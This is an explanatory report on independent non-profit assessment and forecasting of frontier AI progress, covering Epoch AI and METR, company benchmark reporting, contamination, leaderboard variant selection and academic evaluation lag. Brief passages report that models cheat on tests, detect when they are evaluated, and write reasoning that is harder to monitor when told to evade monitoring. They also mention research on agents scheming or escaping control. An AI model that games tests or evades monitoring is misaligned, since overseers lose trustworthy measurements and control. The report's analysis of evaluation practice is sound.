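# Independent non-profit assessment and forecasting of frontier AI progress

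## What does it mean to assess AI progress independently?

In independent assessment of AI progress, people outside the companies that build the most capable AI models measure what those models can do and forecast what later ones will do. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind know the most about their own systems and publish a good deal about them, but legislators, investors and employers also make decisions that depend on how capable these systems are and how fast they are improving. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Jaime Sevilla, director of the research non-profit Epoch AI, explains that it does its data work because, by default, a few people close to the technology hold most of the information and everyone else gets "a limited and delayed view".

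### How a test works

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it. The cutoff is a matter of convention. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets it at performance no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests, so a model can leave the frontier as newer models overtake it.

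Assessors test AI models by giving them tasks, because nobody can tell what a model can do by reading its code or the billions of numerical weights adjusted in training. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare rival models, or this year's model with last year's.

In an invented example, a tester collects 200 bugs from real software, each with an automatic check that passes only when the program works again. She pastes each bug into a chat window, and the model fixes 40 of them. She then connects the same model to a small program that lets it open the files, run the check, read the error message and try again, up to ten times per bug. Now it fixes 120. The model's weights are the same in both runs, and she changed only the test setup, which is the software, tools and instructions around the model. Engineers also call this a harness or a scaffold.

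Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, whether through prompts, tools or a larger computing budget. Because test results depend on it, a success is stronger evidence than a failure. A model that repairs a fault has shown that it can, provided it had not seen the answer before and did not trick the checker. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the tester may have stopped too early. A score is therefore closer to a lower bound on the model's ability than an upper bound, and two organisations can honestly report very different scores for the same model.

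Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it let a small team at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit in Berkeley, test the model for dangerous abilities. The team later became the non-profit METR, whose statement *Clarifying METR's auditing role* reproduces OpenAI's account of the terms. The testers had several early versions of the model but could not fine-tune them (train them further on the kind of task in question). They never had the final version, which could take in longer texts and solved problems better. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement of the released model's risky abilities would require experiments on that final version, with the testers doing their own fine-tuning. The team's failure to find an ability in the early versions was therefore weak evidence that the released model lacked it.

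### Measuring, forecasting and auditing

The tester with her 200 faults was measuring present capability. A forecaster tries to predict what models will be able to do later, or when they will reach a given ability. Forecasts draw on measurements repeated for long enough to show a trend, and on an account of what drives the trend and whether it can continue. Anyone with the same access can check a measurement by rerunning it, but nobody can check a forecast until its date arrives, after people have already made decisions based on it.

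Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as using deep access to a developer's non-public information to verify its claims about safety and security, and to judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. An audit can include capability tests, but it also covers matters that no benchmark measures, such as how well the company protects its models from theft and how its managers decide that a release is safe. This report covers measurement and forecasting, and discusses auditing only where it competes with them for staff, money or access, or shares these with them.

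People in the field blur the terms, and the early tests of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude caused enough confusion that METR rejected the word "audit" for them. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it describes that work as informal pilots or research collaborations. All of it took place under non-disclosure agreements, so METR had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. There was also no formal expectation that the findings would affect the decision to release the models, and METR lacked the access to do a proper evaluation. The first two problems disqualify the work as oversight. The third matters more here, because it would have made the results unreliable as measurements even if METR had been free to publish everything.

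### Who pays, who opens the door, who publishes

"Independent" can refer to who pays for an assessment, who grants access to the model, or who decides what the public gets to read. An assessor can be independent in one of these respects but not in another.

METR had a good claim to financial independence in the GPT-4 case. It is funded by donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it makes heavy use of free access to their models. But OpenAI chose which versions the testers saw, and the non-disclosure agreement kept the results inside the company.

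Epoch AI's position is almost the opposite. It runs its own tests on publicly available models, which requires no special permission from developers, and publishes the results on a public dashboard. But it also sells research and consulting, and some of its reports for clients stay private. In 2025, it reported that its clients had included Google and Britain's Department of Science, Innovation and Technology. At the time, it was also considering whether to test models for AI companies before release. It saw a chance to gain expertise but hesitated because non-disclosure agreements might stop it from sharing what it learned.

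The three arrangements also conflict with each other. A developer has inside knowledge but also a stake in the results, while outsiders may have no stake and, for that reason, often see too little. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of a test or shows whether a company softened or withheld bad results. To learn more, an assessor has to ask the company. Companies that agree usually negotiate a separate contract with each assessor, and outsiders seldom see the terms. Even when the assessor pays for its own work, the company can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of that work.

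### What an assessor needs

An organisation could be independent in all three respects and still produce nothing useful, because the work is expensive and few people can do it. Good elicitation takes the kind of engineers AI companies hire. When Epoch AI started in 2022, *Announcing Epoch* offered salaries from $60,000 for entry roles to $80,000 for senior ones. METR's *Careers* now offers base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", which suggests that assessors have to match the companies' pay. The work also requires increasing skill. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), former METR researcher Lawrence Chan said that models increasingly cheat on tests and can detect when they are being evaluated. Testers then have to work out how such a model would behave when it doesn't detect a test.

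Computing budget also matters, because longer and harder tasks use more computation per attempt. Axios reports that benchmarks that can properly test models' security skills are becoming prohibitively expensive to build.

Outside assessors can have different depths of access to a model. With black-box access, which Brundage and colleagues call typical of most current outside evaluations, the assessor sends in questions and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds some of what lies behind the answers, such as the model's intermediate reasoning or the raw scores it uses to pick each word. White-box access also includes the weights. Time and volume matter just as much as depth. Axios found evaluators who had days instead of weeks before a release and often shared a single connection that cuts off after a set amount of use. A tester working under those limits cannot run a large test, even if her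 contract promises good access.

Some independent assessors also maintain data series for years. Taking the same measurement on fifty successive models reveals much more about the pace of progress than a single score does. Keeping a series going is hard because benchmarks saturate. When the best models score so high that a test no longer separates them, the assessor has to build a harder one and connect the old results to the new. Epoch AI became known for a series that began with the amount of computation used to train each of more than a hundred models. It now also keeps databases on AI chips, investment and data centres.

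All of this depends on stable funding. A two-year grant can pay for a study, but hardly for a ten-year record. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support for assessors "unpredictable and insufficient", though it argues for an industry-financed fund, and a larger shortfall would strengthen that case. State bodies are short of resources too. The UK AI Security Institute's list of recent work by government institutes includes a French paper on what evaluators should prioritise when time, compute, access and expertise are all limited.

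### Who does the work

Developers test their own models and publish the results in system cards, which describe a model's properties and risks. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, sees outside assessment as a way to confirm these results and supplement the companies' expertise. Universities create benchmarks and compile public data, as Stanford does in its yearly AI Index. Government institutes test models on behalf of the state and belong to an international network, NAAIMES (2026), whose members are nine countries and the European Union. Commercial evaluators, such as Artificial Analysis, do benchmarking and analysis as a business. Non-profits are funded mainly by donations and grants, sometimes supplemented by paid work, and have no owners expecting a return.

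Epoch AI and METR are the main non-profits in this field, and both are young. Epoch began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who gathered information on hundreds of machine learning models. Epoch AI now says they believed the industry had too much hype and too little evidence. Their paper on training computation drew wide attention in early 2022, and seven of them founded an organisation that April. By the end of the year it had 13 staff, many of them part-time, and a $1.96 million grant from Open Philanthropy, according to Epoch AI's *2022 impact report*.

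Epoch AI's mission has broadened since its founding. The founders set out to clarify when and how "transformative" AI would arrive, meaning systems that affect society as much as the industrial revolution did. In their founding announcement, they hoped to turn AI forecasting into a proper field, in which analysis of past trends would supply numbers for forecasting models, and the models would help researchers choose which trends to study. Epoch's mission now is to improve society's understanding of where AI is going. It takes no official position on AI policy or on whether faster progress would be good. Its staff disagree about that, and some have acted on their disagreement. One co-founder, Marius Hobbhahn, left to start Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems scheme against their users. Another, Tamay Besiroglu, left with three colleagues to start Mechanize, a company that makes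 data for automating human work.

METR grew out of AI safety research. Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 and set up an evaluation project, ARC Evals, inside the Alignment Research Center. According to an early version of its website, the project had a small team of employees and contractors and had not yet completed "what we consider an authoritative evaluation" of any model. In December 2023 it became a separate non-profit under its present name, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. A few months later, a TIME reporter met Barnes and described safety tests in general as still "far from ready" in *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. That autumn, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from donors, which gave it a much larger budget.

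METR's mission is narrower than Epoch's. METR studies AI agents, models that act on a computer over many steps, to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. For most of its history, it measured what agents can do, from small code edits to AI research without human help. More recently, it has also studied whether agents might take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone would notice. Readers who find loss of control far-fetched can still use METR's measurements, because whether an agent completed a task doesn't depend on that fear. The fear does influence which tasks METR chooses, and an organisation worried about jobs or schooling, for instance, would have built different tests.

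## Why not rely on the figures that AI companies publish?

Developers usually release a new frontier model with a table of its benchmark scores. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement for that model, lists 40 results, many of them beside scores for rival models from Anthropic and Google. There is little reason to suspect that OpenAI made any of them up. It reported 99.9% on a reasoning test, and ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, gave the same figure in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The distortion comes from choices a company makes in producing a true score, most of which readers of the table can't see.

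### Choosing what to report

A company can run far more tests than it publishes and leave out the disappointing results. An EconoTimes article on GPT-6 Astra's scores (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no result for GDPval, the company's own test of professional work, although OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence partly by the ability to do such work. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) called its launch charts "somewhat selected" in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, though he noted that readers could click through to the rest. The first chart compared costs and showed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at its most expensive setting.

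A missing score doesn't always mean that a model did badly. OpenAI gave no scores for two Claude models on three biology and chemistry tests because the models refuse most of the questions. It explained this in a footnote, but it left out many other scores without explanation.

Some published results come from tests that nobody outside the company can run. OpenAI reports six alignment results for GPT-6 Astra, which concern whether the model stays within its instructions. Four of them come from benchmarks that OpenAI labels internal, and rival models have scores on only one of the six.

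OpenAI also selects the score within each row, reporting the highest one the model reached at any effort setting (how long the model reasons before it acts). ARC Prize published the scores for all six settings behind the 99.9%, which ranged from 96.7% to 99.9% and averaged 98.3%. Reporting the highest score instead of the average added less than two points here, but it would add more on a noisier test.

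### Choosing the test setup

ARC-AGI-3 is a test made up of small puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and people can solve all of the games. ARC Prize now runs models on it in two ways. In the standard setup, every model gets the same minimal interface, and between steps it keeps only the notes it chose to write down. In the adapted setup, the model also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and the developer's own software condenses long sessions so they fit in the model's memory.

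Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in the adapted setup and 70.3% in the standard one. The table compares those scores with those of two rivals. The standard scores are from Faisal, and the highest scores are from ARC Prize's *Results* page, which doesn't list the setup used for each score.

| Model | Standard setup | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
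| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

OpenAI's model leads in one column and trails Anthropic's by eleven points in the other, so either company could truthfully claim first place.

Each figure is useful for a different purpose. A researcher who wants to compare models needs to hold everything else fixed, and the standard setup does that. ARC Prize adds that a truly general system should manage with such a plain interface. A business that plans to use Astra wants to know how it performs with the features OpenAI supplies, since its own staff would switch them on. The standard score underestimates that performance. The standard run of the earlier GPT-6 Astra also cost more, at about $26,000 for a score of 62.7%, compared with about $19,000 for the adapted run, which scored 99.9%.

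Published figures can mislead when they compare scores from different test setups. OpenAI listed GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 beside 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests a gain of 92 points. In a footnote, OpenAI discloses that it ran Astra with two changed settings, which it describes as closer to real use and not aimed at this test. The 7.8% came from the official setup, which discarded Sol's reasoning after every action. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI had already measured Sol at 38.3% with retained reasoning and condensed context. When both models use the same setup, the gain is about 62 points with OpenAI's settings, or 55 in the standard setup.

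That is still a very large improvement, and it is evidence against The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Sol had the same two features and got little more than a third of the way.

No test setup is neutral, either. After OpenAI published the 38.3% figure, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet said that companies could not use software built for the benchmark but could use general settings available to every customer, provided they reported the settings and their cost. The Decoder read this as an admission that the official score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

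### Training on or near the test

A model trained on the test questions may recall the answers instead of working them out. This problem, called contamination, can happen without any intent to cheat, because developers train on vast amounts of text from the internet, where published benchmarks end up. The usual defence is to test on held-out problems, which the developer has never had. For this reason, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports top scores only on problems outside the public set. The defence fails if the developer can see the problems, which is why OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that Epoch AI built, caused a dispute.

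In one case, OpenAI tested for contamination itself. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra's training data might have described those flaws, OpenAI built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws in the Chrome browser that had come to light in the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on that version.

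The newer model's 61-point drop from a perfect score may overstate the effect of contamination. The new set may be harder, and some of its flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules, so even a perfect attacker might score below 100%. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%, or to 11.5% with looser limits on run length. The newer model scored well above it on both sets, so their ranking did not change.

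Training on material that resembles a test can also raise a model's score. Chatbot Arena is a public website where a user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Developers whose models take part can collect the requests. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues trained versions of one model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% or 70% Arena data, keeping the total amount of training fixed. On ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions drawn from the Arena, the model's win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70%. The model gained little on other tasks.

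LMArena, which runs the website, objects that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI model as its judge, so the experiment proves nothing about human votes. Singh and colleagues answer in effect that ArenaHard scores correlate at 98.6% with Arena rankings. That correlation holds across models trained in many different ways, but it may not hold for a model trained for one of the two tests. The experiment does show that training on data close to a test can double a model's score on it with little change in general ability. The team estimates that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of such data, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 30%.

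### Publishing the best of many

A company can also enter several versions of a model and publish only the winner. To see why this inflates scores, it helps to know how the Arena turns votes into a rating. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their strengths, a and b:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

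The Arena finds the strengths that best fit all the votes and rescales them to figures such as 1200. Since the number of votes is finite, a measured score differs from the true one by some random error.

Suppose a company submits N variants with the same true score, and let F(x) be the probability that a given variant's measured score is below x. The best measured score is below x only if all N are, which has probability F(x)^N. That is smaller than F(x) whenever F(x) lies between 0 and 1, so the best score tends to be higher than a typical one, on average by ∫(F(x) − F(x)^N)dx. Singh and colleagues prove that this difference is positive whenever there are at least two variants and any measurement error.

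Suppose ten variants all have a true score of 1200, and each measurement has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 points, roughly what the team's own Arena entries had. The expected excess is then 10 points multiplied by a constant that depends on N, the number of variants.

| Variants tested | Expected best score | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1200 | 0 |
| 2 | 1206 | 6 |
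| 10 | 1215 | 15 |
| 27 | 1220 | 20 |
| 50 | 1222 | 22 |

If a company tests ten variants of a model against a rival's single, better model with a true score of 1210, each variant has a 16% chance of scoring above 1210 by luck. The chance that at least one of the ten does is 1 − 0.84^10, or about 82%. The company will probably post a score above its rival's true level without having improved anything.

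Singh and colleagues assembled records of about two million Arena votes, covering 243 models from 42 providers, to find out whether companies did this. Those records left out unreleased models, so the team also collected 5,864 match-ups from the live site between January and March 2025, asking the anonymous models who had made them. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. Meta's total was 43 when they included its entries on the Arena's separate vision leaderboard. They found none from academic laboratories.

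The researchers also tried the method themselves by submitting two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different late versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes both the charge of unfairness and the size of the effect. LMArena writes that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any provider could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models that year. It also promised to state explicitly that every provider may test several variants, which suggests that the existing policy had not made this clear.

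LMArena has the stronger case about the size of the effect. The paper's summary reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants, while its main text reports about 50 points from twenty. LMArena replies that these figures follow from an arbitrary choice of how widely the variants' scores spread, and that the real effect is about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes. A simple calculation gives a similar result. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error is about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical variants should score about 14 points too high. A gain of 100 points from ten variants would need a spread of about 65 points, far more than chance variation in the votes produces.

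LMArena's reply about the identical copies is weaker. It notes that the copies' error margins overlap, so the difference between their scores is statistical noise. That is correct, but a company exploits this noise when it keeps the best of several results. The programmer Simon Willison made a similar complaint about an earlier, shorter response, in which LMArena stressed that it published scores only for models that companies released. A company that uses the scores to choose which model to release follows that rule and still benefits from luck.

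If a provider's variants really differ, however, the one it chooses is better at winning Arena votes, though not necessarily at anything else. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help a provider find its best model.

New votes gradually reduce the effect of luck on a model's score. But the Arena used to publish a score once a model had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. The votes that had identified the best-scoring variant therefore also counted toward its first public score, which is the one that appears in launch coverage. If a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena said it would mark the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in.

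### Incentives in both directions

All of these techniques raise a score, and companies have good reason to want high scores because of investors and customers. But they can also benefit from low scores on tests of dangerous abilities. Some developers have rules that require stronger safeguards once a model passes a threshold, and regulation tied to measured ability has the same effect. OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the area in which it also advertised a perfect score. The released model therefore refuses to write working attacks, and additional safety checks can delay or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work. A company that found a lower level of ability would have avoided some of these restrictions.

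An understated score is also harder to detect than an overstated one. Anyone with access to a released model can rerun a test on which its developer claims a high score. To show that a developer has understated a dangerous ability, an outsider would need a version of the model without safeguards and would have to put at least as much effort into elicitation. A developer can produce a low score without falsifying anything, by ending its elicitation early. OpenAI evidently didn't do this here, since it declared the threshold passed. The pressure to report high scores and the pressure to report low ones don't cancel out, because they act on different tests, so a reader can't correct for them by taking a fixed percentage off every number.

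### The evidence from drug research

Medical researchers have measured how sponsorship affects published results. Most reports of clinical trials declare who paid, so researchers can compare trials that drug companies funded with other trials of similar treatments. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* describes a review of 48 papers by Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. In that review, industry-sponsored studies more often found that a product worked, less often found harms and more often concluded in the product's favour. In 2017, a later Cochrane review pooled 75 comparisons covering more than 8,000 trials. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that it reached the same or similar results as earlier reviews.

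*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 trials that had at least some industry money. Results favoured the sponsor's product in 92% of the trials funded only by industry and in 80% of those with mixed funding. Part of that difference may arise because companies fully fund the trials they expect to succeed.

Animal research on statins, a class of cholesterol drugs, is an exception. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found larger benefits in studies without industry money. Yet the industry-sponsored papers more often drew conclusions favourable to the drug (18 of 19, against 21 of 28). A plausible explanation for the lower estimates is that a company deciding whether to pay for human trials needs accurate measurements, because it will lose money if the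 drug fails. AI developers likewise have good reason to measure honestly when they decide what to train next, but they also have an incentive to make the results they publish look favourable.

AI companies, like sponsors of drug trials, can choose the comparison, the conditions and which results to announce. But the drug evidence can't be used to estimate how much AI results are exaggerated, because AI has no comparable body of matched tests with and without company involvement, and differences in setup would complicate any attempt to build one. Outsiders can rerun a benchmark on a released model in days, whereas repeating a drug trial takes years. That should limit exaggeration in AI, though only for tests and models that outsiders can access.

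### Evaluators who sell to the companies they rank

Commercial evaluators are separate from the developers but may depend on them for income. Chatbot Arena, for example, was launched by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, according to the investment analysts at Contrary Research. It has since become a company, and in September 2025 it began selling private evaluations, with model developers among the intended customers.

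Sacra's *Arena incentives degrade ecological validity*, a note for investors, warns that developers have a growing incentive to tune unreleased models to Arena votes. Their models could then look better on the site than in "a coding repo, support queue, or enterprise workflow". This can happen without anyone selling places in the ranking, because the feedback that developers value on unreleased models also lets them select and tune models for the test.

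Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to ban the withdrawal of scores and set a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time. LMArena's reply outlined changes that included neither. It wrote the reply before it began selling evaluations, so the sales can't explain the refusal, but they make such a limit more expensive to adopt now. A non-profit with paying clients can face the same conflict of interest, as Epoch AI does when it tests models from Google, a past client.

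### The case for the companies' figures

Developers currently have advantages that no outsider can match. OpenAI could run GPT-6 Astra without its safeguards, and during tests on recent Chrome flaws the model found two further, previously unknown vulnerabilities. A tester using the public version would mostly have recorded refusals. Developers also know how their models work best. The independent score for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 was misleading because the official setup discarded reasoning that OpenAI's customers could keep.

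Companies also publish many unflattering results. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, compared with 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1. It also published a lower score than Anthropic's on Artificial Analysis' overall index. It reported that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when testers told the model to evade monitoring, and referred readers to the system card for details. It published the 39.0% on recent flaws alongside the 100% on old ones, and it explained in a footnote that its older model's 5.5% was unfairly low.

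These admissions are good evidence that the company does not simply suppress bad news, but they don't show what else it found, and outsiders can check only some of them. Anyone can rerun Humanity's Last Exam on the released model, but the finding about monitoring rests on OpenAI's own tests. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize uses the developer's expertise but does the measuring itself. It runs the models, allows the developer's general-purpose settings and publishes both scores with their costs. It can do this because it owns the test and the developer gives it the model.

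## Why do universities not fill the gap?

University researchers have no models to sell, so they are natural candidates to check the companies' figures. Many already test AI. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found 18,574 papers, nearly all published between January 2022 and April 2026, that tested named language models on applied work in fields such as medicine, law and coding. Universities much more rarely test every new frontier model on the same tasks soon after its release, year after year.

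### What academic careers reward

Universities hire and promote researchers largely on their publications, and reviewers expect each paper to contain something new. *From Papers to Progress* (2026), a paper on software engineering research, reports that replications and negative results are harder to publish, and that time spent on shared infrastructure may not count towards promotion. One participant complained that "too much effort goes into chasing 'new' rather than consolidating our knowledge".

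Suppose a doctoral student builds a benchmark and tests twelve models on it. She can publish the benchmark and the scores. When a thirteenth model comes out a month later, testing it takes her a few days and adds one row to a table, which no conference will accept as a paper. If she kept testing new models for two years, she would have the kind of record that forecasters need, but probably a weaker CV than a classmate who had built three more benchmarks.

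The quality of benchmark software suffers for the same reason. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) examined the code of AI safety benchmarks and found no significant improvement in its quality over the years studied. Researchers were also no more likely to adopt benchmarks with better code. The paper attributes this to peer review and citation counts, which ignore code, and to short grants, which run out while models keep changing. Early-career researchers who reuse the code then spend time repairing it.

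However, academic reviewers reward novelty only up to a point. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026) cites an experiment in which randomly assigned evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel research proposals. A new benchmark in a familiar format may suit reviewers best, since it is new enough to publish and easy to judge.

*On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* (2026) proposes that universities, public bodies and companies pool benchmarks for their region, but it leaves open who would maintain the benchmarks, how often to rerun them and who would pay for the computation.

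### New papers about old models

*When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) measured how far published research lags behind AI models, using 1,845 publications from 2023 to November 2026, many of them medical. The median publication appeared online 474 days, or almost 16 months, after the release of the newest model it tested.

| Year of publication | Median age of newest model tested | Published after a successor's release |
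|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 246 days | 68.9% |
| 2024 | 482 days | 90.4% |
| 2025 | 557 days | 91.9% |
| 2026 (to 28 November) | 531 days | 97.0% |

The yearly figures are not strictly comparable, because most of the early papers came from existing reviews and most of the later ones from new searches. But this difference alone is unlikely to explain the figures in the last column.

Most of the delay occurs before peer review at the publishing journal. In 545 journal articles with usable dates, the newest model tested was a median of 299 days old when the journal received the manuscript, and the journal then took a median of 137 days. Among articles published after a successor to that model was released, 80.6% were already out of date when the journal received them. The models tested in preprints, which researchers post online without waiting for review, had a median age of 218 days. Instant peer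 review would therefore leave most papers out of date. The dates don't show what happened before submission. Some teams may have started late, and others may have lost months to a rejection elsewhere.

Researchers do move on to newer models, but too slowly to keep up. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found a mean lag of 6.08 quarters, about a year and a half, by the middle of 2026. If medical researchers had kept to the mix of model families they used in 2023, the lag would have reached 10.92 quarters.

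Besides the lag in days, Gringras and Salahshoor measured how much weaker the older models were, using the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI estimates this single scale of model ability from scores on many benchmarks. In the median paper, the best model tested was 10.45 points below the best one publicly available at the time of the test. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 7.9 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier and smaller model from the same company. The gap between the best tested and best available models was growing by about four points a year.

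The size of that gap is uncertain because few papers state when the tests took place, so the pair had to estimate most of the dates. In the 746 papers that gave a date and used a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Authors careful enough to record the date may also adopt new models sooner, so the true median for all papers could lie between the two estimates.

Some of the gap comes from researchers testing a cheaper model when a stronger one from the same family was available, such as GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-4o. Gringras and Salahshoor did not establish why researchers did this. Readers often can't tell when it has happened. A doctor who reads that AI fails at diagnosis, for example, may not know that the study tested a small model with its reasoning switched off. By their estimate, 52.5% of abstracts state conclusions about AI in general rather than the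 models tested. Among full papers on models that can reason before answering, only 21.2% disclose whether reasoning was on.

A legislator who wants to know what the best models can do this year will not find out from a paper about models from 2024. A result about an old model can still be correct and useful. Gringras and Salahshoor don't claim that a frontier model would have passed where the older one failed, and a hospital may learn more from a slow clinical trial than from a quick benchmark.

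### Does the test measure what its name claims?

Testing newer models would not help if the tests were poor. Psychologists call how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure its construct validity. For example, the time someone takes to solve sudoku puzzles shows their skill at sudoku but would be a poor measure of their intelligence.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed benchmarks for this property in *Measuring what Matters* (2025). They narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences down to 445 that introduced a language model benchmark, and had 29 experts answer a set of questions about each.

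One of Bean and colleagues' examples is GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths problems that its makers describe as useful for probing "informal reasoning". A model gets a mark for each short word problem if its final answer is correct. It has to understand the text, work out the steps and do the arithmetic, and the score doesn't separate these skills. When researchers wrote new questions of the same kind, scores dropped significantly, probably because of contamination. Bean and colleagues still consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of school maths, but it isn't valid as a measure of logical reasoning, though people cite it as one.

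Such weaknesses were common. Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they meant to measure, but only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% gave margins of error or ran statistical tests when comparing models, so in the rest a reader can't tell whether a small lead is due to chance. Just 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid.

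All 445 papers had passed peer review, so reviewers evidently did not insist on these things. Validating a test takes time and often leads to a more modest claim, so authors have little reason to do it if nobody asks. In *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues urge conference reviewers to start asking for uncertainty estimates. Epoch AI has taken on some of the checking in its Benchmark Reviews.

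Experts' agreement was only moderate on the 46 papers in the review that two of them read. The sample ends in 2024. The review also can't show that universities build worse tests than companies do, because company researchers publish at the same conferences and the review excluded benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

### Company money and company jobs

AI research used to be done mainly at universities. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. They also found that, across 20 benchmarks, companies held the best result, alone or with a university, 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time from 2020. Thompson told MIT Sloan that academics were being "priced out".

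Industry has since come to produce nearly all notable models. For 2025, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 87 from industry, five from industry-university collaborations, and one from academia alone.

Testing a model doesn't require training one, though, so these figures are a better guide to who builds AI than to who could assess it. The movement of people matters more, because good elicitation depends on skilled engineers. According to an earlier edition of Stanford HAI's index, the share of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada who took jobs in industry rose from 40.9% in 2011 to 70.7% in 2022. By 2024 it had fallen to 62.75%, and Stanford HAI puts academia's share at 31.59%. The size of the fall is unclear, because Wally Boston's *AI in Academia* (2026) gives the 2022 peak in the newer edition as 77%. The number of new PhDs grew by 22% between 2022 and 2024, and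 Stanford HAI reports that all of the growth went to academia, so universities may be recovering some of the people they need.

Many of those who stay have financial ties to the companies. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) searched the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for grants or awards from 14 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Of the 149 professors whose funding they could determine, 77 (52%) had received at least one. The share was 84% when they also counted past jobs and support during graduate study.

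The share would be 29% rather than 52% if none of the other 118 professors had company funding, and 73% if all of them did. Professors counted as funded if they had received even one award at any point in their careers. The four universities are also among the richest and best connected in the field. Among professors who had written about AI ethics, 19 of 33 had company funding, almost the same share as among all AI professors (48 of 83), so there is no sign in these data that companies singled them out.

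Abdalla and Abdalla argue that such money shapes research even when nobody intends it to, because applicants drift towards questions the funder likes. Their evidence is mainly individual cases and a comparison with the tobacco industry. Unlike the reviews of drug trials, they did not compare the findings of funded and unfunded professors, so they show how common the ties were but not how much the ties affected research. Citations can be a temptation as well as grants. *Who is leading in AI* (2023) reports that papers involving companies receive about twice as many citations as other papers, although companies may simply work with stronger researchers.

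Company funding doesn't always prevent criticism. One member of Bean's team disclosed a Meta grant for research on evaluating language models, but the team still found weaknesses in nearly every paper it reviewed.

### University projects that lasted

Stanford's AI Index is now in its ninth annual edition, which shows that a university can maintain a record of AI progress. The index belongs to an institute rather than one professor's research group, and its main product is a yearly report, so updating old figures is part of the staff's job, whereas it would be a distraction for a doctoral student. The index also avoids much of the expense of measurement by using other people's data. Its counts of notable models come from Epoch AI's database, so this part of the record depends on a non-profit continuing to collect data. A yearly edition also goes out of date quickly in this field. The 2026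 counts come from a copy of the database dated 12 February.

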